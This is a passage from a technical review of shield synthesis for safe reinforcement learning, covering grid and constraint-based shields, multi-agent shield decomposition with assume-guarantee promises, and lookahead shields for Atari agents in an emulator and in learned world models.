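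The ball's energy stays constant while it is in the air, just as the car's slack does during braking. The second coordinate also matters, because energy and height determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling. With those two coordinates, the algorithm marks every cell as unsafe.

The table probably overstates the speed-up for the ball. In the 2023 experiments, a grid of 3.6 million cells took 19 minutes and one of 900,000 cells took about two. The speed-up over a grid of 520,000 cells may therefore be closer to a hundredfold than the reported thousandfold.

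The satellite and the ball each have a physical quantity that stays constant, but the pole has no useful one. Brorholt and colleagues therefore started with a coarse grid of 400 cells, on which the full algorithm marks everything as unsafe. They stopped the algorithm after three steps, fitted a cubic curve midway between the resulting boundaries, and measured the pole's rate of turn relative to that curve. In the new coordinates, 400 cells were enough. The cart's position and speed don't affect whether the pole falls, so the shield leaves them out.

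Better coordinates can also make a shield more permissive. In the original satellite grid, a wide ring around the central obstacle counted as unsafe because of rounding. An agent learning under that shield had an average return of 0.786, compared with 1.123 without a shield and 1.499 with the shield in the new coordinates. All three grids are two-dimensional, however. A change of coordinates reduces the number of bins needed per dimension, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

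### Automating and compressing grid shields

*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) builds the sampling method into UPPAAL, a widely used program for modelling and verifying timed systems. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a grid. For the bouncing ball, the tool computed a shield with 1.43 million cells in 218 seconds. In energy coordinates, the shield had 1,300 cells and took 5 seconds to compute.

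Neighbouring cells often permit the same actions, so a second algorithm merges them into larger boxes and stores the result as a decision tree. This reduced the ball's shield from 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions, and the energy version from 1,300 to 79, without changing which actions either shield permits. A small embedded controller can store shields of this size. However, the merging starts from the finished grid, so it doesn't reduce the memory needed for synthesis.

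Without a shield, an agent trained only to minimize the number of hits never hit the ball, and the ball came to rest in all 10,000 test runs. With the shield, the agent hit the ball about 35 times in two minutes, and the ball never came to rest in 10,000 runs. The probability that the ball comes to rest in a shielded run is therefore below about 0.05%, with 99% confidence.

The tool leaves two decisions to the user, and either can make the shield unsound. The first is which variables to include in the grid. Any variable left out keeps its initial value throughout synthesis. This is harmless for a clock that is always zero when the agent acts, but omitting a variable like the car's speed would repeat the mistake of assuming that every car is slow. Because the grid is finite, the user must also decide whether to count going outside it as safe. For the ball, doing so gives a more permissive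 shield, because a very fast ball is not about to come to rest, but in other systems the states outside the grid may be dangerous.

### Writing the shield as constraints on numbers

Another approach works directly with inequalities instead of a grid. Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from statements that are either true or false. LTL modulo theories also allows comparisons between numbers, such as "x is below 10."

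Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, compute shields from such formulas. In their running example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the agent answers with an integer y. There are two rules:

- If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9.
- If x is 10 or more, y must be at most x.

The formula contains the comparisons x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x. The algorithm replaces each with a true-or-false variable, then works out which combinations the agent can bring about for each x. There are three cases. If x is 10 or more, the agent can make either or both of the comparisons involving y true. If x is 9, it can make exactly one of them true. If x is below 9, it can also make both false by choosing a y greater than x but no greater than 9. An ordinary LTL program can solve this small game, even though x has infinitely many possible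 values.

While the agent runs, the shield checks which case applies and whether the agent's answer is allowed. Suppose x is first 5 and then 10, and the agent answers 11 when x is 10. The first rule requires an answer above 9 and the second requires an answer of at most 10, so the shield replaces 11 with 10. If several replacements are possible, the shield can choose the one closest to the agent's answer.

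The difficulty of synthesis depends on the number of comparisons rather than the number of cells. Each case is a set of true-or-false combinations. Three comparisons have eight combinations, which allow up to 2⁸ = 256 sets, and five comparisons allow more than four billion. Most of these sets can never occur, but the algorithm has to rule them out. The algorithm can save time by treating every x below 10 as 9. The shield remains correct but blocks some safe answers, such as y = 2 when x = 0.

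On 13 specifications from an earlier method, the new shields averaged 0.157 milliseconds per output, compared with 0.557 milliseconds for the earlier method's shields. Both are fast enough for most robots.

### Whether a safe answer always exists

A specification is realizable if the agent can satisfy it whatever the environment does. The example above is realizable because the agent can always answer 10. For a shield, realizability means never reaching a stuck state. On a grid, the corresponding condition is that the system starts in a cell that remains unmarked.

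Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to a robot that has no map. A laser scanner measures the distance to obstacles in a fixed set of directions. The robot also receives its position, orientation and target, and chooses how fast to drive and turn. Before deployment, a solver checks that every possible observation leaves at least one permitted action. The shield then replaces any forbidden velocity with the closest permitted one. Without a shield, the trained robot reached its target in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%. Kim and colleagues report that the shield protects the robot with little effect on its success rate.

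The shield by Kim and colleagues can also enforce rules that depend on the past, such as not returning to the same region for a set number of steps, which keeps the robot from driving in circles. In general, no algorithm can decide realizability for formulas that refer to a variable's previous value. Kim and colleagues avoid such references by rewriting the formula to state where each action will lead, and they prove that realizability is then decidable. For this rewriting to work, the current state and action must exactly determine the relevant part of the next state, so the proof doesn't cover a robot whose wheels sometimes slip.

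A formula can also be realizable without expressing what the designer meant. Kim and colleagues illustrate their notation with an agent on a line that must never go below zero, where each action a is added to the position x. Their deliberately simplified rule forbids actions below −1 when x is below 1. An agent can always obey this rule, but at x = 0.5 the rule permits a = −0.8, which takes the agent to −0.3. The correct rule, x + a ≥ 0, is just as short.

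If a specification is unrealizable, the designer needs to know which requirements conflict. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for a short sequence of inputs that defeats every possible agent. One example again uses integers, with two rules:

- If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1.
- If x is 2 or more, y must be below x.

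The algorithm writes out the rules for k steps and uses a solver to search for inputs that cause a violation whatever the agent answers. With k = 1 there are none. With k = 2 the solver finds x = 1 followed by x = 2, which would require an integer greater than 1 and less than 2. The designer can see the conflict from this example and could fix it by allowing y to be any real number, since answering 1.5 every time would then satisfy both rules.

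Sometimes no fixed sequence works because the environment has to react to the agent's earlier responses. The method can also search for these reactive strategies, but the solver then has to handle a harder formula. Any strategy it finds proves that the specification is unrealizable, but finding none within k steps doesn't prove that the specification is realizable. Grid synthesis is less helpful when it fails, since a grid with every cell marked unsafe doesn't show which requirement or cell size caused the problem. Brorholt and colleagues list explanations for unsafe cells as future work on UPPAAL COSHY.

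### Short programs as shields

A shield for a trained neural network can also be a few lines of code. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Aegis and compares it with an earlier one, VRL. Both use a simple backup policy that a verifier has proved safe, but they have different criteria for switching to it.

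In their quadcopter example, the state consists of the angle η and the angular velocity ω. The VRL shield predicts the next state and evaluates a polynomial with 15 terms. If the result is positive, the shield switches to the backup policy. The Aegis shield computes the backup command directly:

κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

If the network's command differs from κ by more than 0.59, the shield replaces it with κ. At η = 0.5 and ω = 0.2, κ is about −0.50, so the shield permits a command of 0 and replaces a command of 0.2.

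Aegis finds the backup policy by repeatedly proposing coefficients, looking for a state from which they fail, and using that state to improve them. It then searches for the threshold that causes the fewest unnecessary interventions. Across eight control systems, the resulting shields corrected every unsafe command. Compared with VRL, they reduced added running time by a factor of 2.2, memory use by a factor of 3.9, and the number of interventions by a factor of about 1.5.

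The simpler formula should help more as the number of variables grows. A general polynomial of degree four has 15 terms in two variables but 1,001 in ten, while a linear backup policy needs one coefficient per variable for each command. However, the proof that the backup policy is safe doesn't show that every command within 0.59 of the policy's command is safe, so that threshold needs separate evidence.

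### Verifying the network before shielding it

After training, the network no longer changes, so a verifier can check it directly. The verifier divides the possible inputs into regions and tries to prove, for each one, that the network never chooses a forbidden action. The shield then needs to run only in the regions where the proof fails. Rodríguez and colleagues cite *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) as an application of shields based on numerical constraints.

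For the braking car, the verifier might prove that the network never accelerates when the slack is below 20 metres and the speed is above 5 m/s. The shield could then stay off in that region and save computing time. But this shield, unlike an ordinary one, needs access to the network and protects only the version that the verifier checked. Retraining invalidates the division into regions, so the method can't replace an ordinary shield during learning.

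## Splitting one large shield into several small ones

A change of coordinates makes a shield easier to compute for a single machine, but each additional machine adds variables. The numbers of states multiply, as they did with the extra robots in the corridor, so a single shield for ten agents with 1,000 local states each would have to cover 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ joint states. The numbers of actions multiply too, so nine cars that can each brake, coast or accelerate have 3⁹ = 19,683 joint actions at every step.

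Most violations involve only a few agents, and a collision usually involves two. If each agent has 1,000 local states, a shield for two agents has a million joint states. With ten agents, even a separate shield for each of the 45 possible pairs would require only 4.5 × 10⁷ joint states in total. But each small shield leaves out agents whose actions can still cause a violation, so the shields need some coordination.

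### Dividing the map into regions

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two shield designs. Their centralised shield receives every agent's state and proposed action. If the combination of actions is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. On their four grid maps, they could not synthesise this shield for more than two agents.

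Each factored shield covers one region, such as a 3-by-3 block of cells, and checks whichever agents are inside it. An agent that wants to cross a border asks to leave one shield and join the other. If both shields accept, it crosses. Otherwise it takes a default safe action, such as staying put. However large the map is, two agents have at most 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of positions for a 3-by-3 block, since each agent is either in one of the nine cells or outside. The number still grows exponentially with the number of agents a shield can handle at once, so the method suits agents that rarely crowd together.

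In two navigation tasks with four agents, factored shields prevented every collision over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, the agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. But the border requests can cause delays. On the two-agent maps, agents with factored shields needed 0.3 to 2.1 more steps to reach their targets than agents with a centralised shield.

Both designs must observe the joint state and communicate at every step. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also chose the regions by hand. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute shields during the run and merge those of nearby agents. These shields have a limited lookahead horizon, so they don't guarantee safety beyond it.

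### Removing the communication

Two robots are on opposite sides of a doorway that fits only one of them. Each can wait or enter, and the only unsafe outcome is both entering. If they can't communicate, each robot needs its own list of permitted actions, and every combination of actions from the two lists must be safe.

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive such lists from a centralised shield. For each state of the shield and each observation, their algorithm starts with one safe joint action, such as both robots waiting, and then tries to add actions one at a time. It can let robot A enter, because B's only option so far is to wait. It can't then let B enter as well, because both could enter together, so A has the right of way.

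The algorithm also rejects an action if adding it would leave some agent unable to work out the shield's next state, because the agents can't see which actions the others chose. They do need a common observation, such as their relative positions. Melcer (2024) reports no collisions in grid tasks during training or evaluation, compared with thousands during unshielded training.

This removes the communication but not the cost of synthesis, because the algorithm needs a centralised shield as its input.

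### Relying on promises in a fixed order

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses assume-guarantee reasoning to avoid computing the centralised shield. This technique proves that a large system is correct by proving something smaller about each component. Each agent has a promise, a local safety property that its own shield enforces.

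Their main example is a line of cars. Every second, each car brakes, coasts or accelerates, changing its speed by −2, 0 or 2 m/s. Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so a car can also reverse. Each controlled car observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. The environment controls the front car. The safety property is that every gap stays above 0 and below 200 metres.

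The obvious local property is for each car to keep its own gap within these limits. This works for the rearmost car, but no shield can enforce it for the others. If the car behind hits a middle car, both stop and lose control, and the middle car can then no longer avoid the car in front. The solution is to let the middle car rely on a promise that the car behind won't hit it. The method works as follows:

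1. Choose a promise for each agent, so that all the promises together imply the global safety property.
2. Put the agents in an order. Each agent may rely only on promises made by agents earlier in the order.
3. For each agent, remove from the model all behaviour that would break those earlier promises.
4. Keep only the variables that the agent observes, and synthesise a shield for its own promise. An observation counts as safe only if every full state that matches it is safe.

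In the line of cars, the order runs from back to front. The rearmost car relies on no other car, the next car relies on the rearmost car's guarantee, and so on.

Let φ₁, …, φₙ be the promises in order. The theorem assumes that, for every i, agent i's shield enforces φᵢ in the model where φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁ already hold. Then the shields together enforce every promise in the original system, provided that their permitted actions can be combined in every state.

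The proof takes the agents in order. Agent 1's shield relies on no assumption, so φ₁ holds. Agent 2's shield is correct if φ₁ holds, so φ₂ holds, and the same argument applies to each agent up to n. Earlier shields may block more behaviour than their guarantees require, but this is harmless because removing moves can't create a new unsafe run.

The proof fails if the promises depend on one another in a circle. Suppose each robot at the doorway can see both positions, and both promise that they will never be in the doorway together. If each relies on the other's promise, step 3 removes from each model the case where both enter. Entering then never causes a collision in A's model, so A's shield permits it. B's shield permits it for the same reason. The robots can then collide even though each shield is correct under its assumption, because neither shield makes the other's assumption true.

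| Shields at the doorway | Permitted combinations |
| --- | --- |
| One joint shield | Both wait; only A enters; only B enters |
| Separate shields, no promises | Both wait |
| A promises to wait, B relies on it | Both wait; only B enters |
| Each relies on the other to prevent a collision | All four, including the collision |

### Synthesis times

Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a joint shield for three cars, two of them controlled, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the computation done. With speeds in steps of 2 m/s and gaps in whole metres, three cars have about 160 million joint states. Reducing the maximum gap to 50 metres cuts this to about 10 million. The joint shield for that smaller problem took 78 minutes to compute, while the separate shields took 3 seconds.

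Computing the shield for one car with the full 200-metre limit took 6.5 seconds. All controlled cars follow the same rules, so Brorholt and colleagues reused this shield for all nine agents in a line of ten cars. A joint shield with the same discretisation would have to cover about 5 × 10³² states.

Their other example is a chemical plant with ten production units, each controlled by an agent that observes only a shared timer and the volume in its own tank. No tank may exceed its capacity, and the two units that supply the consumers must never run empty. One of these two can't meet peak demand from its external supplier alone, so its shield relies on a guarantee that the units upstream won't run empty. These guarantees follow the flow through the plant, where a unit may supply several others. The plant needed only two different shields, one for units with one outgoing pipe and one for units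 with two, and computing them took less than a second.

The four designs differ in what they need during synthesis and while the agents run:

| Design | Synthesis covers | Needed at each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centralised (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues) | All agents together | Everyone's state and proposed action |
| Factored (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues) | One region and a limited number of agents | The joint state, plus requests at borders |
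| Decentralised (Melcer and colleagues) | All agents together, then a decomposition | A common observation, no messages |
| Assume-guarantee (Brorholt and colleagues) | The variables one agent observes | That agent's own observation, no messages |

### Training agents one after another

Promises can also simplify learning. When several agents learn at once, each has to adapt to others whose behaviour keeps changing. Brorholt and colleagues instead train one agent, fix its policy and move on to the next. This requires an order in which no agent's observations depend on agents trained later.

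The shields make such an order possible for the cars, because each car reacts to the one in front but no longer has to account for being hit from behind. Training can therefore run from front to back, opposite to the direction of the promises, so that each car trains behind the same driver it will follow in use.

Each car's score is the sum of its gaps over 100 seconds, and lower is better because it means closer driving. With ten cars, shielded agents acting at random had a total score of 71,871, or an average gap of about 80 metres. A single policy choosing all nine actions barely improved on this, even with more training. Training the cars one after another reduced the total to as little as 26,435, or about 29 metres per gap. Both methods used the same shields, learning algorithm and total number of episodes, so the difference comes from splitting the learning problem.

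Brorholt and colleagues also trained unshielded cars with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent learning algorithm, and a penalty of 1,600 for each step in an unsafe state. Many of these policies had costs above 100,000, mostly because of penalties, and a substantial share of test runs were still unsafe after training. The best policy had a cost of only 16,854, but its cars drove very close together, at the risk of a crash. The shielded cars had no violations in testing. In the chemical plant, training one agent at a time gave a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded policy and 291 for the best MAPPO policy.

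A drawback of sequential training is that each agent minimises only its own cost. For example, a car near the front has no incentive to drive smoothly, even if this would let the cars behind it follow more closely.

### Lost permissiveness and properties that don't decompose

Separate shields block some behaviour that a joint shield could permit. At the doorway, if the robots' independent lists allow both "only A enters" and "only B enters", they also allow both robots to enter. To prevent that, separate shields must block at least one of the three safe combinations.

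The loss can be much larger in the line of cars. Suppose two controlled cars are driving at 20 m/s with a clear road ahead. A joint shield could let them drive one metre apart, because it could require the rear car to brake whenever the front car does. A separate shield for the rear car must keep enough distance for anything the front car may do, including braking until it reverses at 10 m/s.

If the rear car coasts for one second while the front car starts to brake, the front car is then 2 m/s slower than the rear car. Both cars then brake equally hard, so the gap shrinks by 2 metres a second for 14 seconds, until the front car reaches its top reversing speed. Including the partial losses at the start and end, the gap shrinks by 30 metres, so the rear car's shield must block coasting unless the gap is larger than that. The shield can't assume that the front car will brake more gently, because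 the front car's shield already relies on a guarantee about the rear car, and the reasoning would be circular.

For some safety properties, splitting the shield leaves the agents no choice of action. Melcer and colleagues give the example of a rule that an even number of agents must choose a certain action. With ten agents and two actions each, half of the 1,024 combinations are safe. But if a shield allowed its agent both actions, one of them would make the number odd, whatever the other agents chose. Separate shields can therefore permit only one combination, which the designer has to fix in advance.

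Choosing good promises also takes work. Brorholt and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, although the global property suggested most of them.

### Checking circular promises together

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows circular promises by checking all of them at once. The algorithm adds a monitor for each promise to the joint model. In every state, it looks for a list of actions for each agent such that any combination of one action from each list keeps all the promises and leads to a state that also has such lists. It removes states without such lists until every remaining state has them. If the starting state remains, the promises are sound.

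At the doorway, this check rejects lists that let both robots enter. It accepts either a promise that A waits or a promise that B waits. The program can store both options and, during training, favour the one that earns the team more reward. It switches only between episodes, so every episode runs under a set of promises that has passed the check.

In one of the six benchmarks, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Because the others might step off their plates, a shield has to keep the runner out of the doorways unless they promise to stay. In three of the benchmarks, including this one, ordinary separate shields can't enforce the chosen property. In the other three, Adalat and colleagues report that promises increased the reward and brought it close to that of a shielded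 learner with central control. Each result comes from only three training runs.

However, the check covers the joint state space again, which removes the main saving. The default benchmarks have two or three agents. The benchmark with the line of cars has three cars, speeds from 0 to 2 m/s and gaps of up to 20 metres, and the program tested 12,001 sets of promises and found 22 safe ones. So the ordered method remains the better choice for ten cars, while the joint check suits small teams whose members have to rely on one another.

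Splitting a shield is harder still when agents see different parts of the state. The shields in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) prevented all collisions between two or three agents on small grids. But when three agents on a 4-by-4 grid could see only one cell in each direction, the more permissive of the two shields failed to find a safe set of actions in 41% of runs. When the agents could see two cells, the failure rate fell to 2%.

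## Searching ahead in the emulator: Atari games

The methods so far all need a model that a program can analyse, either written by hand or learned from data. Atari games don't come with such a model, but they can be played in an emulator, a program that imitates the Atari 2600 console closely enough to run the original game code. A shield can find out where an action leads by saving the emulator's state, trying some moves and then restoring the saved state.

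### Why synthesis fails on these games

The console has only 128 bytes of RAM, and its cartridges typically hold 2 to 4 kilobytes of code, according to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the standard software for training agents on Atari games. But 128 bytes are 1,024 bits, so the RAM alone has 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible settings, and the full state also includes registers and timers. A game reaches only a small fraction of these settings, but there is no simple way to find out which.

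A safety-relevant abstraction would avoid most of that count, but the designer would have to know which bytes matter and how they change, and the rules for those changes exist only as machine code. The learning environment treats the emulator almost entirely as a black box, sending it joystick moves and then reading the screen and two memory addresses that store the score and the number of lives. For Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues picked three quantities by hand. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wanted shields for 31 games and found the RAM so hard to interpret that they didn't use it even to define simple safety properties.

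The agent doesn't see the emulator's full state. It receives frames of 210 by 160 pixels, and Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that a single frame usually doesn't determine what happens next. A picture of a ball, for example, doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

### Bounded-prescience shielding

The shield of Giacobbe and colleagues computes nothing in advance. It protects an agent that has finished training, and before each action it searches the next H steps of the game:

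1. Save the emulator's state.
2. Simulate the agent's own policy for H steps and check every state on the way. If they are all safe, restore the saved state and let the agent act.
3. If a state is unsafe, roll back and try other actions, in the agent's order of preference, until some sequence of H actions stays safe.
4. Restore the saved state and take the first action of that sequence.
5. If no sequence stays safe, restore the saved state and follow the original policy.

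In Freeway, a bird has to cross a busy road. If the agent wants to move up and the simulation shows a car hitting the bird, the shield looks for a way to avoid the car after moving up. If there is none, it blocks *up* and tries the agent's next choice.

This is the lookahead calculation of Jansen and colleagues without the probabilities. The emulator is deterministic, so the risk of an action is either 0 or 1, and it is 0 if at least one safe path of H steps begins with that action. The program computes this risk only for the current state. It does so during play, as in online shielding, but at every step rather than only between junctions. This is practical because the emulator can pause the game while the shield searches.

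The shield can allow an action that has only one safe continuation, because it runs again at the next step and can steer the agent onto that continuation. It therefore guarantees that the agent takes an action with a safe H-step continuation whenever one exists. As with any limited horizon, that continuation may end just before an unavoidable accident.

In a stuck state, the shield stops intervening. This satisfies the formal definition of bounded safety, which places no requirements on the agent when every path is unsafe. But a violation four steps away is better than one on the next step, because a later search may find a way out beyond the original horizon. The shield could have used its search results to choose the sequence of actions that stays safe longest.

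*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another way to choose the replacement action. When the agent's action proves unsafe within the next N steps, the shield interrupts the agent and simulates further play, in a learned model or a simulation engine, to find the replacement with the highest predicted reward.

### The cost of looking ahead

With n actions, there are up to nᴴ sequences of H actions. The Atari joystick has nine positions and a button, which gives 18 actions, so a horizon of five steps allows 18⁵ = 1,889,568 sequences. Simulating all of them takes only about two million emulator steps because the sequences share their early moves. At 6,000 frames a second, the top speed that *The Arcade Learning Environment* reports, a single decision would take five and a half minutes, even if each step lasted only one frame. A sixth step would multiply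 the time by 18. Looking one second ahead, or 60 frames, would take about 10⁷⁵ steps. The environment's developers tried breadth-first search, which explores all short sequences before any longer ones. It reached only about a third of a second ahead, even though it skipped duplicate actions.

As long as the agent's own policy stays safe, the shield simulates only one sequence, so a horizon of five takes five steps instead of two million. Unsafe states are rare in most games, so this is usually what happens.

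When the policy runs into danger, the amount of computation depends on how soon the violation comes. In Assault, the player's gun heats up with each shot, and the player loses a life if it overheats. If the gun is about to overheat, a single simulated step shows that another shot is unsafe, and the search can skip all 104,976 sequences that begin with it. The search takes the most computation when every sequence leads to a violation at the very end of the horizon, because it then has to try nearly all of them.

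The shield also stores unsafe sequences from one step to the next. Many games respond to fewer than 18 actions, and most now offer only the actions that have an effect by default, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, a page of the emulator's current documentation. With six actions, a horizon of five has 7,776 sequences. The number of sequences still grows exponentially with the horizon, however, and Giacobbe and colleagues found that the computation required did too.

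### Labelling unsafe states

The emulator supplies the dynamics, but it doesn't know which states are unsafe. Giacobbe and colleagues wrote labelling functions by hand, using the history of actions, frames, scores and lives. They fall into three groups:

- **Lives.** A state is unsafe if the life counter is lower than in the previous state.
- **Score.** In Boxing, the opponent wins by a knockout after landing 100 hits, and the player can't lose points in any other way. The function therefore adds up the lost points and labels the state unsafe when they reach 100.
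- **Pixels.** The life counter doesn't show whether a player in Assault died from overheating or from an enemy. To separate the two, the function checks for certain colours at certain places on the screen. Other functions in this group track the positions of objects.

The pixel tests took the most work and are the most prone to mistakes. The results can't reveal such mistakes, because the same tests control the shield and count the violations. If a test misses some cases of overheating, the shield permits them and the evaluation records those runs as safe.

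The properties also differ in difficulty. A property is *shallow* if, for every unsafe state, the agent could still have stayed safe from some state at most ten frames earlier. Avoiding overheating in Assault is shallow because the player can always stop firing. So is staying in bounds in the basketball game Double Dunk, because the player could have moved the other way a few frames earlier.

A property is *minimal* if an agent has to satisfy it to score even 10% of the human reference level. An example is hitting at least one pin in Bowling. The published abstract instead defines a minimal property as one that an agent acting at random satisfies more than half the time.

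### How safe the trained agents were

Before adding any shields, Giacobbe and colleagues checked how well existing agents satisfied the properties. Other researchers had trained these agents with leading algorithms, including DQN, an early deep-learning method for Atari, and IQN, a later method that estimates the whole range of possible future rewards.

The audit ran each agent from 30 starts of its game, each with a different number of idle moves before the agent took control. Both the games and the agents were deterministic, so each start led to exactly one run. Following all 30 runs to the end therefore covered every state the agent could reach from those starts, which makes the audit a proof for those 30 starts only. An agent satisfied a property if all 30 runs were safe.

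The full paper and the published abstract describe slightly different sets of experiments:

| | Full paper | Published abstract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Properties | 43 | 42 |
| Trained agents | 7 | 6 |
| Properties that every agent violated | 24 | 24 |
| Properties that every agent satisfied | 4 | 4 |

The full paper tests seven agents on 43 properties, and the agent satisfied the property in 72 of the 301 analyses (24%). No algorithm reached a safety score of 50%. In most of the other analyses, the agent violated the property in all 30 runs, with few results in between. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that most agents satisfy most properties most of the time.

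But many of the properties are very demanding. In every game with a life counter, one property forbids losing any lives, and a Bowling property requires a strike on every throw. Giacobbe and colleagues call their choice of properties highly subjective. All agents violated 24 of the properties, but this result reflects the strictness of the properties as much as the agents' behavior.

The shallow properties are a better test, because satisfying them takes almost no planning. Agents still violated three of them in the full paper, and every agent violated the rule against overheating in Assault. The score in Assault doesn't distinguish a death by overheating from any other, so training gives the agent no particular reason to learn this rule. Agents with higher rewards tended to have more safe runs, with a correlation of 0.69, but a high reward did not make an agent reliable.

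### What the shield changed

With a horizon of five steps, the DQN and IQN agents satisfied all the shallow properties in every run, without further training. A horizon of three steps was enough for them to satisfy the simple properties they had violated. In the smaller set of experiments, the unshielded agents satisfied the four shallow properties in 5% to 86% of runs, depending on the property, according to a conference poster by Giacobbe and colleagues. With the shield, all six agents satisfied all four properties in every run.

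The shield also helped with some difficult properties, mainly those that an agent already satisfied in most of its runs without the shield. For these properties, the shield only had to correct an occasional mistake shortly before it would have caused a violation.

But the shield made little difference on most of the difficult properties. The DQN agent had no safe runs for 26 of the 43 properties, with or without the shield, and the same was true of the IQN agent for 21. In the published abstract, the number of properties that every agent violated fell only from 24 to 22, and one of the two no longer violated by every agent was shallow.

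The share of safe runs also understates the shield's effect in these games, because a run counts as unsafe after a single violation. An agent that loses one life scores the same as an agent that loses all of them, so the shield may have prevented some deaths even in games where that share stayed at zero.

Average rewards rose only slightly. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest this is why training doesn't remove the violations, since an agent that optimises its score has little to gain from avoiding them.

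### Violations that start before the horizon

In a game that runs at 60 frames a second, five steps last only a twelfth of a second if the agent chooses an action every frame, or a third of a second if the game holds each action for four frames, which is a common setting.

In Bowling, a ball can miss all the pins hundreds of frames after the throw. The shield searches only five steps ahead, so while the ball is far from the pins, it finds every sequence safe and permits every action, including the bad throw. By the time the miss is within the horizon, no action can change the ball's course. The shield then finds no safe sequence and lets the original policy continue, so it never blocks an action, even though it eventually predicts the miss correctly.

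Bowling is only an illustration, since even without a shield, the agents in the smaller set of experiments all hit at least one pin. But the same thing can happen with any trap that is longer than the horizon, such as the conveyor belt into acid that Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) describe in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*.

A longer exhaustive search isn't a realistic solution. If the miss comes 300 frames after the throw and the agent chooses an action every four frames, it makes 75 choices, which allow about 10⁹⁴ action sequences. Even with only two actions to choose from, there would be about 4 × 10²².

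A faster search could try each of the 18 actions once and let the agent's own policy choose the rest. Looking 300 frames ahead would take 5,400 simulated frames, or about a second at full speed. This would expose a bad throw before the agent makes it. But it would also reject actions that are safe only if followed by moves the policy wouldn't make, so the shield could no longer distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones that the agent would handle badly. This may be a good tradeoff for a shield that only has to protect one fixed policy.

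### Games with random outcomes

A single safe sequence is enough only if the agent can count on following it. The agent could do so in the experiments, where nothing was random after the start, but researchers now usually run these games with randomness during play. In a deterministic game, an agent can do well by memorising a list of moves and ignoring the screen. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions, which sometimes make the game repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The emulator's current environments do this with a probability of 25% by default.

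Bounded safety requires only that a safe path be possible, however unlikely. In the corridor, the robot might walk along the ledge without slipping, so a safe path always exists and the shield would never block the walk. A worst-case version would have to find a plan that works for every outcome. With sticky actions, the game can repeat a move any number of times, so in the worst case the agent never regains control. The shield would then need probabilities and a threshold, like the probabilistic shields for grids.

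Another common setting holds each action for three, four or five frames, chosen at random. A worst-case search could handle this because each action has only three outcomes, but with 18 actions and five steps, the number of possible sequences would rise from 1.9 million to about 459 million.

### What the pixels are for

The shield hardly uses the screen images that the agents play from, so these experiments are less like controlling a robot with a camera than they appear. The emulator is an exact model of the dynamics. The shield starts its search from a copy of the emulator's own state, so it doesn't have to work out the state from images. Only some of the labelling functions use pixels, and they look for known colours in clean, simple graphics.

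If the neural network misreads the screen and steers the bird towards a car, the simulation still shows the collision. The shield corrects errors of perception as easily as errors of judgement because it doesn't depend on how the agent interprets the screen. It is therefore useful for any policy that runs in a simulator, whatever the policy's internal design.

A robot with a camera can't use the shield this way. It can't restore its surroundings to a saved state, and even a perfect simulator would need the location of everything around the robot as input, which the robot has to infer from its images. The Atari results therefore show that a shield can protect an agent that acts on pixels, but they provide no evidence that the shield itself can predict danger from pixels. Goodall and Belardinelli keep the same safety labels for Atari but replace the emulator with a world model, a neural network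 that learns to predict the game from what the agent observes.

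## Looking ahead in a learned world model: Atari from pixels and Safety Gym

A world model learns from the frames, actions and rewards the agent has recorded, so a shield can use it to predict where an action leads without saving and restoring the real environment. This makes lookahead possible during training and, in principle, on a robot with a camera, but the predictions can now be wrong.

### How a world model learns to predict

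The main experiments use DreamerV3, a learning algorithm built around a world model. The model describes the current situation by a latent state, a compressed set of numbers with two parts: h, which carries information from the past, and z, which adds what the current frame shows. At each step:

1. A recurrent network computes h from the previous latent state and the last action.
2. An encoder computes z from h and the current frame.
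3. A transition predictor estimates z from h alone, without the frame.
4. Further networks predict the frame, the reward and whether the episode ends.

Training makes the predictions in step 4 match the recordings and brings the estimate in step 3 closer to the encoder's result in step 2. The model can then run without frames by feeding its own estimates back in. Because h carries information from earlier frames, the latent state can include the direction of a moving ball.

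DreamerV3 trains its policy entirely on these imagined runs. They are only 15 steps long, because errors accumulate with each step.

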